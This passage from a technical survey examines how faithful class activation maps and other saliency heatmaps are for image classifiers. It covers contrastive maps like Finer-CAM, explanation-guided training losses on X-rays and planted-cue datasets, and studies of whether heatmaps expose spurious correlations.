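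So neither the word "causal" in a method's name nor a high score for overlap with an object's outline is evidence that its maps are faithful. Recent work still relies on both. *Diffusion-CAM* (2026) makes maps for models that take in images and write text by refining a whole passage step by step. Its "causal debiasing" module alone has a reported object IoU of 24.11%. Another module dims the context, which raised the ratio of foreground to background brightness from 2.19 to 2.41, but dimming the background raises this ratio whether or not the model uses the background. These figures come from different models and images than those of CONTA or CI-CAM, so they don't show whether the newer method removes context better.

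### Which network the new map explains

CONTA, CI-CAM, counterfactual co-occurring learning and the category step of C-CAM all retrain the classifier, so their maps, like those of Debiased-CAM, explain the new classifier rather than the original one. The new classifier may rely on the background less, and the gains in classification accuracy (from 75.6% to 79.4% on birds with exchanged backgrounds) show that retraining changed more than the heatmap. But the test pictures have the same typical backgrounds as the training pictures, so the accuracy doesn't show whether the shortcut is gone. That could be tested by showing the network the same bird on water and on land.

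CONTA's maps have an additional complication, because its classifier receives a mask as well as a picture. A horse may be bright in the CAM partly because the mask, which comes from many other pictures, indicated that a horse was likely to be there. This does no harm in segmentation, where the classifier is used only to produce outlines. It matters if someone presents the CAM as an explanation of how a network recognises horses from the picture alone.

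Counterfactual co-occurring learning has an optional step that adjusts the network on the test pictures. It raised accuracy on birds from 78.3% to 78.9% with Inception v3. The network changes from one group of test pictures to the next during this step, so maps made for different groups explain different versions of the network.

### Contrastive maps

Contrastive methods leave the network as it is and change the question. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, start from two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala. The blue body raises the scores of both species, so their ordinary maps for the same photograph are almost identical. The birds differ mainly in the colour of their wings. Finer-CAM shows this by explaining a difference between two scores:

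D = S_c − γ S_d

Here S_c is the score of the target class and S_d is the score of a similar reference class. γ sets the strength of the comparison. At γ = 0 the result is the ordinary map, and at γ = 1 any feature that supports both classes equally disappears. The default is 0.6, which dims shared features without removing them. In Grad-CAM, the weight of each feature map becomes its weight for the target class minus γ times its weight for the reference class. Finer-CAM normally averages these weights over the three most similar classes before it makes the map, and it needs no images of those classes.

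Zhang and colleagues masked the 5% of pixels that each map highlighted most strongly, then measured how much more the probability fell for the correct class than for the most similar class. On CUB birds, the difference was 0.112 for Finer-CAM and 0.101 for Grad-CAM. The ordinary area under the deletion curve was 0.024 for both. Finer-CAM is therefore slightly better at finding what separates two species, but no better at finding what supports the correct one. Unlike the overlap scores of the causal methods, the masking test measures faithfulness, but only to the comparison between the two classes.

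With only two classes, as in the dog-and-wolf example, the decision depends entirely on the contrast between them, so the map should leave out snow that counts equally towards both. For such tasks, *Divisive Decisions* (2025) subtracts the wrong class's map from the right class's map.

DiffCAM extends the idea to models that produce a list of features rather than class scores. Eshghi and colleagues describe it as comparing distributions of features, so the reference is a set of pictures instead of a class. The choice of pictures determines what the map can show. For a photograph of a dog in snow, the snow stands out if the reference pictures show dogs indoors, but not if they show other dogs in snow.

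### When two classes share the shortcut

With more than two classes, a contrast can leave out a cue that decides the answer. Suppose the dog-and-snow network now distinguishes three breeds using the same features as before. Its training pictures showed huskies and malamutes in snow and beagles on grass, so snow supports huskies and malamutes equally.

| Breed | Weight of dog feature | Weight of snow feature | Score with snow | Score without snow |
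|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Malamute | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| Beagle | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The network answers "husky", but without the snow it would answer "beagle". The snow therefore decides the answer. Whether a contrastive map for "husky" shows this depends on the reference class and on γ:

| Map for "husky" | Value on the dog | Value on the snow |
|---|---|---|
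| Ordinary CAM | 2 | 3 |
| Compared with malamute, γ = 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Compared with malamute, γ = 0.6 | 1.76 | 1.2 |
| Compared with beagle, γ = 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Averaged over both references, γ = 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

At full strength, the comparison with the malamute removes the snow completely. The map correctly explains why the network scored "husky" above "malamute", but a reader who took it to explain the answer "husky" itself would conclude that the network uses only the dog. At the default strength, the snow remains visible but is no longer the brightest area. The comparison with the beagle shows only the snow, because the dog feature counts in favour of "beagle" and the ReLU sets its negative value to zero.

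A user would normally choose the reference that hides the snow, because the natural references for Finer-CAM are classes with similar weights, and sharing a shortcut makes two classes' weights similar. Averaging over several references helps only if at least one of them doesn't share the cue. If the three most similar classes were all breeds photographed in snow, the average would still dim the snow.

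Zhang and colleagues suggest a use of contrastive maps that could expose some shortcuts. One can use a model such as CLIP to map a trait that experts use, like a blackbird's red shoulder patches, and compare that map with the map of what separates the species. If the two differ strongly, the classifier may be using something else, or the list of traits may be incomplete. This can reveal a shortcut that separates the two species, but it would miss the snow in the husky and malamute example, because comparing the two classes has already removed it.

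## Training a network to keep its map on the object

Comparing a classifier's map with the traits that experts use can show that the classifier relies on something else, but it doesn't change the classifier. Explanation-guided learning makes the comparison part of training. People mark which regions of the training images matter, and the training algorithm penalises the network when its map differs from the marks. This is meant to improve the map by correcting which evidence the network relies on.

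### A loss on the map

The quantity that training tries to reduce has two parts:

L = L_pred(f(x), y) + λ L_map(M, G)

L_pred is the ordinary classification loss, which compares the network's output f(x) for an image x with the correct class y. L_map measures the disagreement between the map M and the marked region G, and the constant λ sets the weight of this term. Debiased-CAM's map loss fits the same formula, but its target is another network's map instead of a region marked by a person.

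In the dog-and-snow example, L_map could be the share of the map's mass that lies off the dog, which is 0.6 for the original network and zero for the retrained one. Both networks give the photograph the same "dog" score, so if the other classes' scores are also equal, they have the same classification loss. Training on the labels alone therefore doesn't favor the network that uses the dog. Training with the mask does, because it adds 0.6λ to the snow-reliant network's loss.

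### Right for the Right Reasons

An early version of this method, and the one that later work cites most often as its starting point, comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their map is the input gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one pixel changed slightly. Unlike Grad-CAM, it has a separate value for every pixel and doesn't use feature maps. The map loss is

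L_map = Σₙ Σ_d ( Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )²

Aₙ_d is 1 if someone has marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, xₙ_d is the pixel's value, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k. Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients on relevant pixels instead, but decided against it because even a relevant pixel can have a small gradient when the network's prediction is far from changing, and nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be.

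In their main image test, the researchers added a small grey square to a corner of each picture in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The shade of grey depended on the digit in the training pictures and was random in the test pictures. A small network that reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary digits reached only 55% on these, although its training accuracy was 99.6%. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and trained with the map loss, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits, which is good evidence of model correction.

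Another experiment shows that the loss can determine which of two equally good rules a network learns. Ross and colleagues made 5 × 5 pixel images in two classes. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule could classify every image, but ordinary training always produced a network that used the corners. Penalising the gradients at the corners made the network use the top row instead. This required marking the corners on about 5% of the training images, or on only 50 images (0.2%) if every training batch included some of them.

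The usual way to choose λ is to try several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out images. This fails if the held-out images contain the same cue, because the network that relies on it will do best. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the two parts of the loss are about equally large. In their tests, a much larger λ made the classification loss negligible by comparison, and the network did no better than guessing.

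### Grad-CAM penalties on chest X-rays

Medical studies often apply the loss to Grad-CAM, which produces a separate map for each diagnosis. This is useful for chest X-rays because one image can show several abnormalities in different places. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, trained networks to detect 14 abnormalities and compared each abnormality's map only with the boxes radiologists had drawn for it, so a map for an enlarged heart was not rewarded for covering a box around a lung lesion.

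They scale each map to run from 0 to 1 and keep only the values of at least 0.5. Writing M⁺ for what remains and G for the area inside the boxes, the penalty is

ℓ = 1 − Σᵢⱼ M⁺(i, j) G(i, j) / Σᵢⱼ M⁺(i, j)

The map doesn't have to fill the box, since a rectangle drawn around a lesion also contains healthy tissue. The loss averages the penalties within each abnormality first and then across abnormalities, so that common ones don't dominate it.

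The training set had 12,000 X-rays, and the validation and test sets had 1,500 each. Faruqui and Dubey trained one convolutional network, EfficientNet-B1, and three vision transformers, varying λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The table compares ordinary training (λ = 0) with the strongest guidance (λ = 1). The F1 score combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of actual findings that the network reports, and a perfect score is 1.

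| Network | Map's mass inside the boxes | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 14.0% → 62.5% | 0.690 → 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.2% → 55.1% | 0.617 → 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 6.0% → 40.3% | 0.632 → 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 9.5% → 57.0% | 0.683 → 0.699 |

Guidance changed the maps greatly but had little effect on the diagnoses. Most of the change in the maps came with the weakest guidance, λ = 0.1, at which EfficientNet-B1 already had 55.3% of its map's mass inside the boxes. Faruqui and Dubey trained each configuration only once, so the small differences in F1 may be due to chance.

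These results have more than one possible explanation. The networks may have switched from irrelevant regions to the marked ones and stayed about as accurate. They may also have relied on the marked regions all along, and Grad-CAM misplaced the evidence before the training. Or the maps may have moved while the networks still relied largely on the same evidence. A removal test could help distinguish these cases, but the study did not include one. The test X-rays also came from the same collection as the training X-rays, so a shortcut would have worked on both. Faruqui and Dubey caution that better alignment with the boxes does not establish causal faithfulness.

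Their earlier study, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), found a similar pattern in 224 models for seven yes-or-no diagnoses. As λ rose from 0.25 to 1, more of the maps' mass fell inside the boxes while median accuracy stayed about the same. Average accuracy fell slightly, so strong guidance evidently made some models less accurate.

### From a better map to a better model

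The case for explanation-guided learning depends on a chain of reasoning:

1. The map shows what the network relies on.
2. Training with the map loss moves the map onto the marked region.
3. The network can lower the map loss only by changing what it relies on.
4. The trained network therefore relies on the marked region.
5. The marked region contains the proper evidence for the label, so the network will still work when the spurious cue is gone.

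Ross and colleagues argue that constraining a model's explanations should change its behaviour if "explanations faithfully describe a model's underlying behavior". This condition has to hold for the networks this training produces, not just for ordinary ones. Step 3 is the weak point, since other researchers have shown that a network's maps can change while its predictions stay practically the same. A map that is a good indicator of what an ordinary network relies on may stop being one when training optimises the map directly.

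The last step can also fail, because a network's errors may not come from a particular part of the image. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested several ways of using masks in training, including the loss from *Right for the Right Reasons*. They began with artificial images, in which the network had to tell whether there were one or two crosses. In training, the answer could also be read from which lower corner contained a mark, but this relationship was reversed in the test images. The ordinary network relied on the mark and consistently got the test images wrong. The methods that used masks prevented this, although the two that penalised gradients trained unstably and never reached the best performance. On these images, networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses also did better on the test.

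That relationship disappeared on real X-rays. Viviano and colleagues selected training images in which a disease was correlated with the hospital or the angle of the X-ray, then changed the correlation in the test images. Training with masks still improved performance, but networks with better maps did not reliably perform better. They suggest that the root of the problem "may not always be spatially defined". If one hospital's X-rays have higher contrast, for example, that cue is present in the lungs as well as around them, so a lung mask cannot exclude it.

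Hundal and colleagues report more favourable results from photographs of pets and flowers and from breast ultrasound scans. Their loss is the average map value outside the object minus the average value inside it. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training in most of the 18 combinations of network and dataset. The largest gain was on the ultrasound scans, where a ViT rose from 70.3% to 82.3%, though another ViT fell from 86.6% to 84.0% on pets. The maps also did better on faithfulness tests, with a deletion area 39% lower and an insertion area 35.3% higher than for networks guided by rough regions from CLIP.

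The comparison with CLIP is also evidence against the argument, because the CLIP-guided networks were about as accurate as those trained with proper masks, even though their maps missed most of the object. For the transformer Swin on pets, the IoU was 5.1% with CLIP's regions and 73.2% with proper masks, but the accuracies were 91.5% and 90.6%. The location of the map therefore seems to explain little of the gain in accuracy. The experiments also had no planted cue, so they don't show whether the networks with better maps relied less on shortcuts.

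### A test with three planted cues

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, designed an experiment to separate these effects. They pasted small pictures of clothing in ten classes onto photographs, and the network had to name the item of clothing. Because the researchers made the images themselves, they had an exact mask for each one. They planted one of three cues:

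- a coloured square in the upper-left corner
- a type of background photograph that went with the type of clothing
- a colour tint over the whole image

The cue matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. With ten classes, a random cue would match in 10%. Another version of the dataset had no informative cue. Each dataset had 20,000 training images. The researchers used each one to train two kinds of network, a ResNet18 from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

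They compared four training objectives, each of which adds a different loss to the classification loss:

| Objective | What the added loss rewards |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Naming the clothing correctly when it appears alone on a uniform background |
| Uncertainty | Giving all classes the same probability when the clothing is covered |
| Invariance | Having little of the map's mass outside the clothing |
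| Alignment | Having a map with the same pattern as the mask |

Sufficiency and Uncertainty use the mask to make new training images and do not involve a map. Invariance and Alignment constrain the map, as explanation-guided learning usually does. This map was the plain input gradient, as in Ross and colleagues' work, so the results apply only indirectly to Grad-CAM penalties. The researchers also tried all four objectives together, following an earlier method, VisFIS.

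#### Does accuracy improve when the cue stops working?

The ordinary networks used the cues. The more often the cue matched the clothing in training, the better they did on test images with the same correlation and the worse they did on images with a random cue. Sufficiency most clearly improved results on the random-cue images, with average gains of up to 4.8 percentage points. The objectives that constrained the map improved results by at most 1.6 points on average.

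The networks improved mainly where the cue was strong, with no notable gain on datasets without an informative cue. Sufficiency worked best for the coloured square and the strongly correlated backgrounds, which disappear when only the clothing is kept. It worked less well for the tint, which also colours the clothing. Uncertainty rarely helped. Several of the improved networks did worse on images where the cue still worked, as expected if they had stopped using it.

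The reported gains are probably somewhat too high for every objective, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the λ with the highest accuracy on the random-cue images and then measured the gain on those same images. A developer who doesn't know about the cue has no such images for choosing λ.

#### Does the network rely less on the cue?

To measure reliance directly, the researchers showed each network the clothing without the cue and the cue without the clothing. They then took the difference between the two accuracies:

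Φ = A(clothing only) − A(cue only)

A positive Φ means that the network does better with the clothing than with the cue. For the ordinary ResNet18 and the coloured square, Φ was negative at every strength, so the network did better with the square alone than with the clothing alone. Sufficiency raised Φ most reliably, again for the square and the strongly correlated backgrounds. Invariance and Alignment had smaller and less regular effects.

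This test favours Sufficiency, because the images used to train it show clothing on the same kind of uniform background as the test images. Some of its higher accuracy on clothing alone may come from having trained on similar images. Sufficiency also had the highest accuracy on random-cue images, which do not give it this advantage because they are complete pictures.

#### Do the maps look better?

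The order was reversed on plausibility. Invariance and Alignment raised the share of the map's mass on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, while Sufficiency had a smaller effect. This is partly by design, because the Invariance loss is the share of the mass that lies off the clothing, and the test measures the share that lies on it.

The researchers made maps with six methods, and the improvement was clearest in the plain gradient and two closely related methods. It was weaker and less consistent in Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. If the networks had fully switched to relying on the clothing, these three methods should have shown the switch too. The weaker improvement in their maps suggests that training changed the gradient more than it changed what the networks relied on.

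#### Are the maps more faithful?

The faithfulness test extends the deletion test by also removing pixels in the reverse order, from the lowest map value to the highest. With a faithful map, the network should keep its original answer much longer in the reverse order. With Hᵢ (highest first) and Lᵢ (lowest first) equal to 1 if the answer is unchanged after step i, and 0 if it has changed, the score over n steps is

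DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Hᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

The cubed factor gives the early steps the most weight. No objective improved this score consistently. Invariance and Alignment raised it in some cases, mainly for gradient-based maps of the ResNet18, while Sufficiency often lowered it. When backgrounds matched the clothing 95% of the time, Sufficiency made the network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but the score fell for all six kinds of map.

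The most instructive case combined all four objectives on the images with a 95% square. The ResNet18 became more accurate on random-cue images and relied more on the clothing and less on the square. Its maps also moved to the clothing, but the faithfulness score fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps moved further than the network's reliance did. The square still had some influence, which the new maps understated. The original maps had scored well because they highlighted the square the network was using. In terms of the four cases set out earlier, the network had moved part of the way from using the cue to not using it, but its maps already looked like those of a network that didn't use it.

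The results for the vision transformer supported the same conclusions, though that model was less affected by the cues from the start and had less room to improve. Dembinsky and colleagues compare the outcome to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### Better localisation of brain tumours

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of tumour in brain scans, with and without a loss called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency. This loss requires the Grad-CAM map to flip when the scan is flipped from left to right, and to differ from the maps of other scans. Training used no tumour outlines, so this is not explanation-guided learning in the strict sense. The study used radiologists'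 outlines only to score the maps afterwards.

The data were 3,064 slices from 233 patients. The researchers divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other four, so no patient appeared in both the training and the test set. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the map loss |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
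| Maps whose brightest pixel is on the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Map's mass on the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both measures of localisation improved. Of the three measures of faithfulness, insertion improved, deletion got worse and the third stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the typical variation between the five groups, and they were reversed for meningiomas, one of the tumour types, where insertion fell from 0.96 to 0.90 and deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41. The evidence therefore supports a gain in localisation but not a consistent gain in faithfulness. All the training runs used the same random seed, so the study does not show how much the results would vary between runs.

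The same dataset shows why a map on the tumour could mislead. Akter and colleagues cite earlier research showing that other parts of these scans also predict the tumour type, partly because of how people selected the slices. For pituitary tumours, the ordinary network was 94.87% accurate with only 3.21% of its map's mass on the tumour. The network may still have used the tumour, because a small tumour can occupy less than one cell of the Grad-CAM grid. But if it uses the surroundings, moving the map to the tumour without changing that reliance would give false reassurance.

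### Relying on a cue that isn't there

A network can also use the absence of a cue as evidence. Suppose a network that classifies skin lesions gives every image a "benign" score of 1. Its "malignant" score is 2 if the image has no coloured patch and −1 if it has one. The network therefore predicts "malignant" when there is no patch and "benign" when there is one. The map for "benign" does not highlight the patch, because the patch does not affect the benign score. A loss that penalises this map for highlighting the patch would therefore be zero, even though the patch alone determines the prediction.

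Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, found this kind of reliance in a trained network. They used ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs in which coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions. To control the cue, they added an artificial patch to every benign training image and no malignant ones. They compared ordinary training with two versions of the map loss. The usual version penalises the "benign" map where it falls on the patch. The extended version also penalises the "malignant" map of the same images. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over five runs.

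| Training | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch added | Benign, with patch | Benign, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0% | 100% | 4% |
| Penalty on the "benign" map | 88% | 17% | 96% | 66% |
| Penalty on both maps | 88% | 43% | 91% | 74% |

The map alone makes the usual penalty look more successful than it was. On images with the training correlation, the share of the map on the patch fell from 40% to 8%. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch also rose sharply, so the network no longer needed the patch to recognise a benign lesion. But adding a patch to malignant lesions still reduced accuracy from 88% to 17%, which shows that the network still relied on the absence of a patch to recognise a malignant lesion.

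The extended penalty raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch to 43%, while the share of the map on the patch fell only from 8% to 7%. Adding the patch still lowered accuracy on malignant lesions by 45 points, so much of the network's reliance on it remained. Hesse and colleagues conclude that their strategy removes the bias, because average accuracy on images without patches (81%) was the same as for a network trained on unbiased data, but the table does not support so strong a conclusion. The extended penalty also roughly doubled the computation required.

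The original loss from *Right for the Right Reasons* partly avoids this problem because it sums over all classes. In the invented example, the gradient of that sum at the patch is about −2.3, so the loss would penalise the patch. Grad-CAM penalties are more vulnerable to the problem because the ReLU would hide the patch even in the "malignant" map. The chest X-ray loss has a further gap. It applies only to abnormalities present in the image, so it would not penalise a hospital's marker that counted against a diagnosis.

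Classifiers trained on real photographs also rely on absent features. Hesse and colleagues looked for image patches that suppress individual units in standard ImageNet classifiers and pasted them into pictures that normally activate those units strongly. In VGG19, these patches lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 0.94, while random patches lowered it to 2.68. In the examples they examined, the suppressing patches often came from similar classes, such as another breed of dog. Such reliance can be legitimate, because the absence of one breed's features is evidence for another.

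### When the marks identify the cause

The method is most likely to work when people know which part of the image determines the label, or which part cannot. The grey squares on the digits are a clear example. The researchers knew the squares were irrelevant to the digit, the squares did not overlap anything relevant, and the test with random shades confirmed that the network had stopped depending on them.

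Physics can supply such knowledge in real applications. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Talies, Breitbarth and Melching, who trained networks to locate the tip of a crack in a material. They used the stress field around the tip as the target for the map, a graded physical quantity rather than a hand-drawn outline. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that constraining the map can be useful when the target reflects the process that produced the data. An object's outline gives weaker guidance because a spurious cue can lie inside it, as the faces do in the doctor-and-nurse pictures.

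Marking what is irrelevant is often easier than marking what is relevant. Someone who notices a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray can rule it out without knowing which lung tissue indicates pneumonia. When the cue is this easy to separate, cutting it out of the training images may work better than constraining the map, judging by the results for Sufficiency. But whatever fills the gap must not become a cue itself, and cutting depends more on accurate marks. Ross and colleagues chose a penalty partly because human marks can be imprecise. If a radiologist's box cuts off the edge of a lesion, cropping the image to the box removes that evidence, whereas a penalty only discourages the network from using it.

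## Whether a map can reveal a cue nobody suspects

Cropping, masks and penalties all require someone to know that the cue exists. For years nobody knew that the copyright notices in PASCAL VOC were a cue, although they were clearly visible. Developers often make heatmaps hoping to find a shortcut they hadn't thought of, which is harder than confirming a suspicion. A developer who suspects a hospital's marker can choose X-rays that have one, make the map for the diagnosis that goes with it, and look at one corner. Without a suspicion, the developer doesn't know which images, class or part of the map to check.

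Whether a map can reveal a cue also depends on the kind of cue. A printed tag is visible and sits in one place, so a map can point to it. A tint or a blur covers a large area. If a network recognises a class by a tint, the map may correctly be brightest on the object, and a reader will assume that the network uses the object's shape. If an image lacks the cue, the map has nothing to highlight, even if the cue's absence decided the answer, as it did for the malignant lesions without a coloured patch.

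### Networks with a known fault

Adebayo, who led the work on the randomisation check, also led the main study of this problem, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained networks on images with planted cues and tested whether explanations could expose those cues. The networks had to judge a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, or name a dog's breed. They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a text tag with a hospital's initials, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

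Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that a network will use it, so they measured each network's reliance with a "spurious score". For a cue that goes with class j, it is

SC = P( f(x with the cue) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

where f(x) is the class the network chooses for an image x without the cue. Suppose a network assigns 100 untagged hand X-rays to other stages, and adding the tag changes 90 of those answers to "pre-puberty". The score is then 0.9. The researchers called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class. Networks in between took no part in the comparison.

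They tested four kinds of heatmap that trace gradients back to individual pixels: the plain input gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one) and Guided Backpropagation. They did not test Grad-CAM or any other class activation map, so applying their findings to CAMs requires other evidence.

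#### Three measures

Each measure compares two heatmaps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and values above 0.75 as high.

- The known-cue measure takes the spurious network's map of an image with the cue and compares it with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
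- The cause-for-concern measure takes an image without the cue and compares the spurious network's map with the normal network's map. A high value is bad, because someone who inspects only such images would see nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure takes an image with the cue and again compares the two networks' maps. A high value is bad, because the normal network then appears to use the cue as well. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal cue-only map.

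The table gives the results for the tag. The values for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were mostly close to those for the plain gradient.

| Measure | Hands: gradient | Hands: Guided Backpropagation | Dogs: gradient | Dogs: Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
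| False alarm, against the cue-only map | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The known-cue values show that the maps highlight a tag when the network relies on it, and the results for stripes were similar. None of the four methods reliably revealed the network's reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

The last row of the table makes the success with the tag less convincing. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient of the normal network resembled the cue-only map more closely (0.76) than the gradient of the spurious network did (0.71). A developer who suspected the tag and checked whether the map highlighted it could therefore have wrongly rejected a normal network. Guided Backpropagation has the highest known-cue values but also the highest false-alarm values. This fits its failure on the randomisation check, since a method that mostly traces edges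 will outline a sharp-edged tag whichever network it explains.

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps give no sign of an unknown cue. Yet on their scale, 0.37 means the two networks' maps of the same untagged X-ray look rather different. The tag may not have caused this difference, because two sound networks trained from different starting weights can also produce different maps. Testing whether the tag caused it would require many networks of each kind. In practice, a developer has only one network and no sound copy to compare it with.

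#### What 200 people made of the explanations

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one of the two groups of participants knew that the model might rely on a spurious cue.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, and some saw only the model's predictions. Others saw the output of TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. The rest saw the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

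| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led people who had not been told about cues to clearly reject the spurious model. Of those who had been told, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2.

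The heatmaps may still have had some effect. Among people who received no warning, those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, one point below those who saw only predictions, and the difference was statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and one point is a small difference in this study. People who knew about possible cues but saw only predictions, with no explanation, gave the spurious model a higher median rating than the normal one.

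TCAV's advantage also depends on someone already suspecting the tag, because they have to define it as a concept before TCAV can test for it. For the hand X-rays, the researchers defined six other concepts, all bones or joints that a radiologist would inspect. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between the spurious and normal networks. TCAV had trouble detecting blur even when the researchers tested for it directly.

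Some of these findings probably hold for CAMs, and others may not. Guided Backpropagation raises false alarms because it traces edges, which Grad-CAM doesn't do. The difficulty with blur applies to any heatmap, because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of, and a CAM shows the location on a coarser grid.

### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the three measures are hard to interpret. They tested the measures on invented heatmaps. One set was ideal, highlighting the cue for spurious networks and the object for normal ones, and another was pure noise. The noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure and 0.996 on each of the other two, almost the same as the ideal maps (1.000, 0.991 and 0.990). Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images,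 so the similarity index probably depends heavily on how researchers generate and scale the maps.

The Explainer Divergence Score is an alternative that replaces the human user with a classifier, a second neural network that predicts whether an explanation came from a spurious or a normal network. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from networks that were not part of its training data. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

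The idea comes from information theory. If half of the explanations come from each kind of network, the lowest loss any classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

ℓ = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if both kinds of network produce the same explanations equally often, and 1 if no explanation ever comes from both. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead of the loss because their classifiers were rarely good enough to reach this minimum. Accuracy also allows a direct comparison of heatmaps with other kinds of explanation. It is a lower limit, since a better classifier might find more.

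For each cue, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks from different starting weights. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. This design addresses the objection to the cause-for-concern measure, because a difference that comes only from random starting weights doesn't help the classifier with new networks.

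The images were simple computer-generated shapes, two-dimensional in dSprites and three-dimensional in 3dshapes. The cues were a small square in the top-left corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. Integrated Gradients produced the heatmaps. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on all images and on the hardest ones, which neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class associated with it.

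| Planted cue | dSprites: all images | dSprites: hardest images | 3dshapes: all images | 3dshapes: hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

So the heatmaps contain information about the shortcut even when the cue is diffuse or missing from the image. Influential training images did better than heatmaps on dSprites (79.5% to 88.7%) but worse on 3dshapes (67.5% to 86.7%). Extracted concepts generally did worst.

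The result contradicts the earlier study less than the titles suggest. Cardozo and colleagues accept that people often cannot perceive this information, and they write that the heatmaps of the hardest 3dshapes images show no obvious sign a person could use. The shortcut was also unknown only in a limited sense, because the classifier had learned from 140 networks labeled by whether they relied on that cue. A developer who can plant a cue and train 200 networks can instead add the cue to some test images and calculate the spurious score. Testing for discovery would mean training the classifier on networks that rely on squares and then giving it networks that rely on stripes.

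It is also uncertain what the classifier recognised. The kinds of network differed in their training data as well as in their reliance on the cue. Any lasting trace of the difference in data, such as a change in the overall strength of the gradients, would have been enough to tell them apart. The classifier's 100% accuracy on images unrelated to the cue makes such a trace quite likely. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that a spurious cue may change how a network processes unrelated classes. If so, the trace would be a real symptom of the shortcut, but it still wouldn't identify the cue.

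### Grad-CAM on images without the cue

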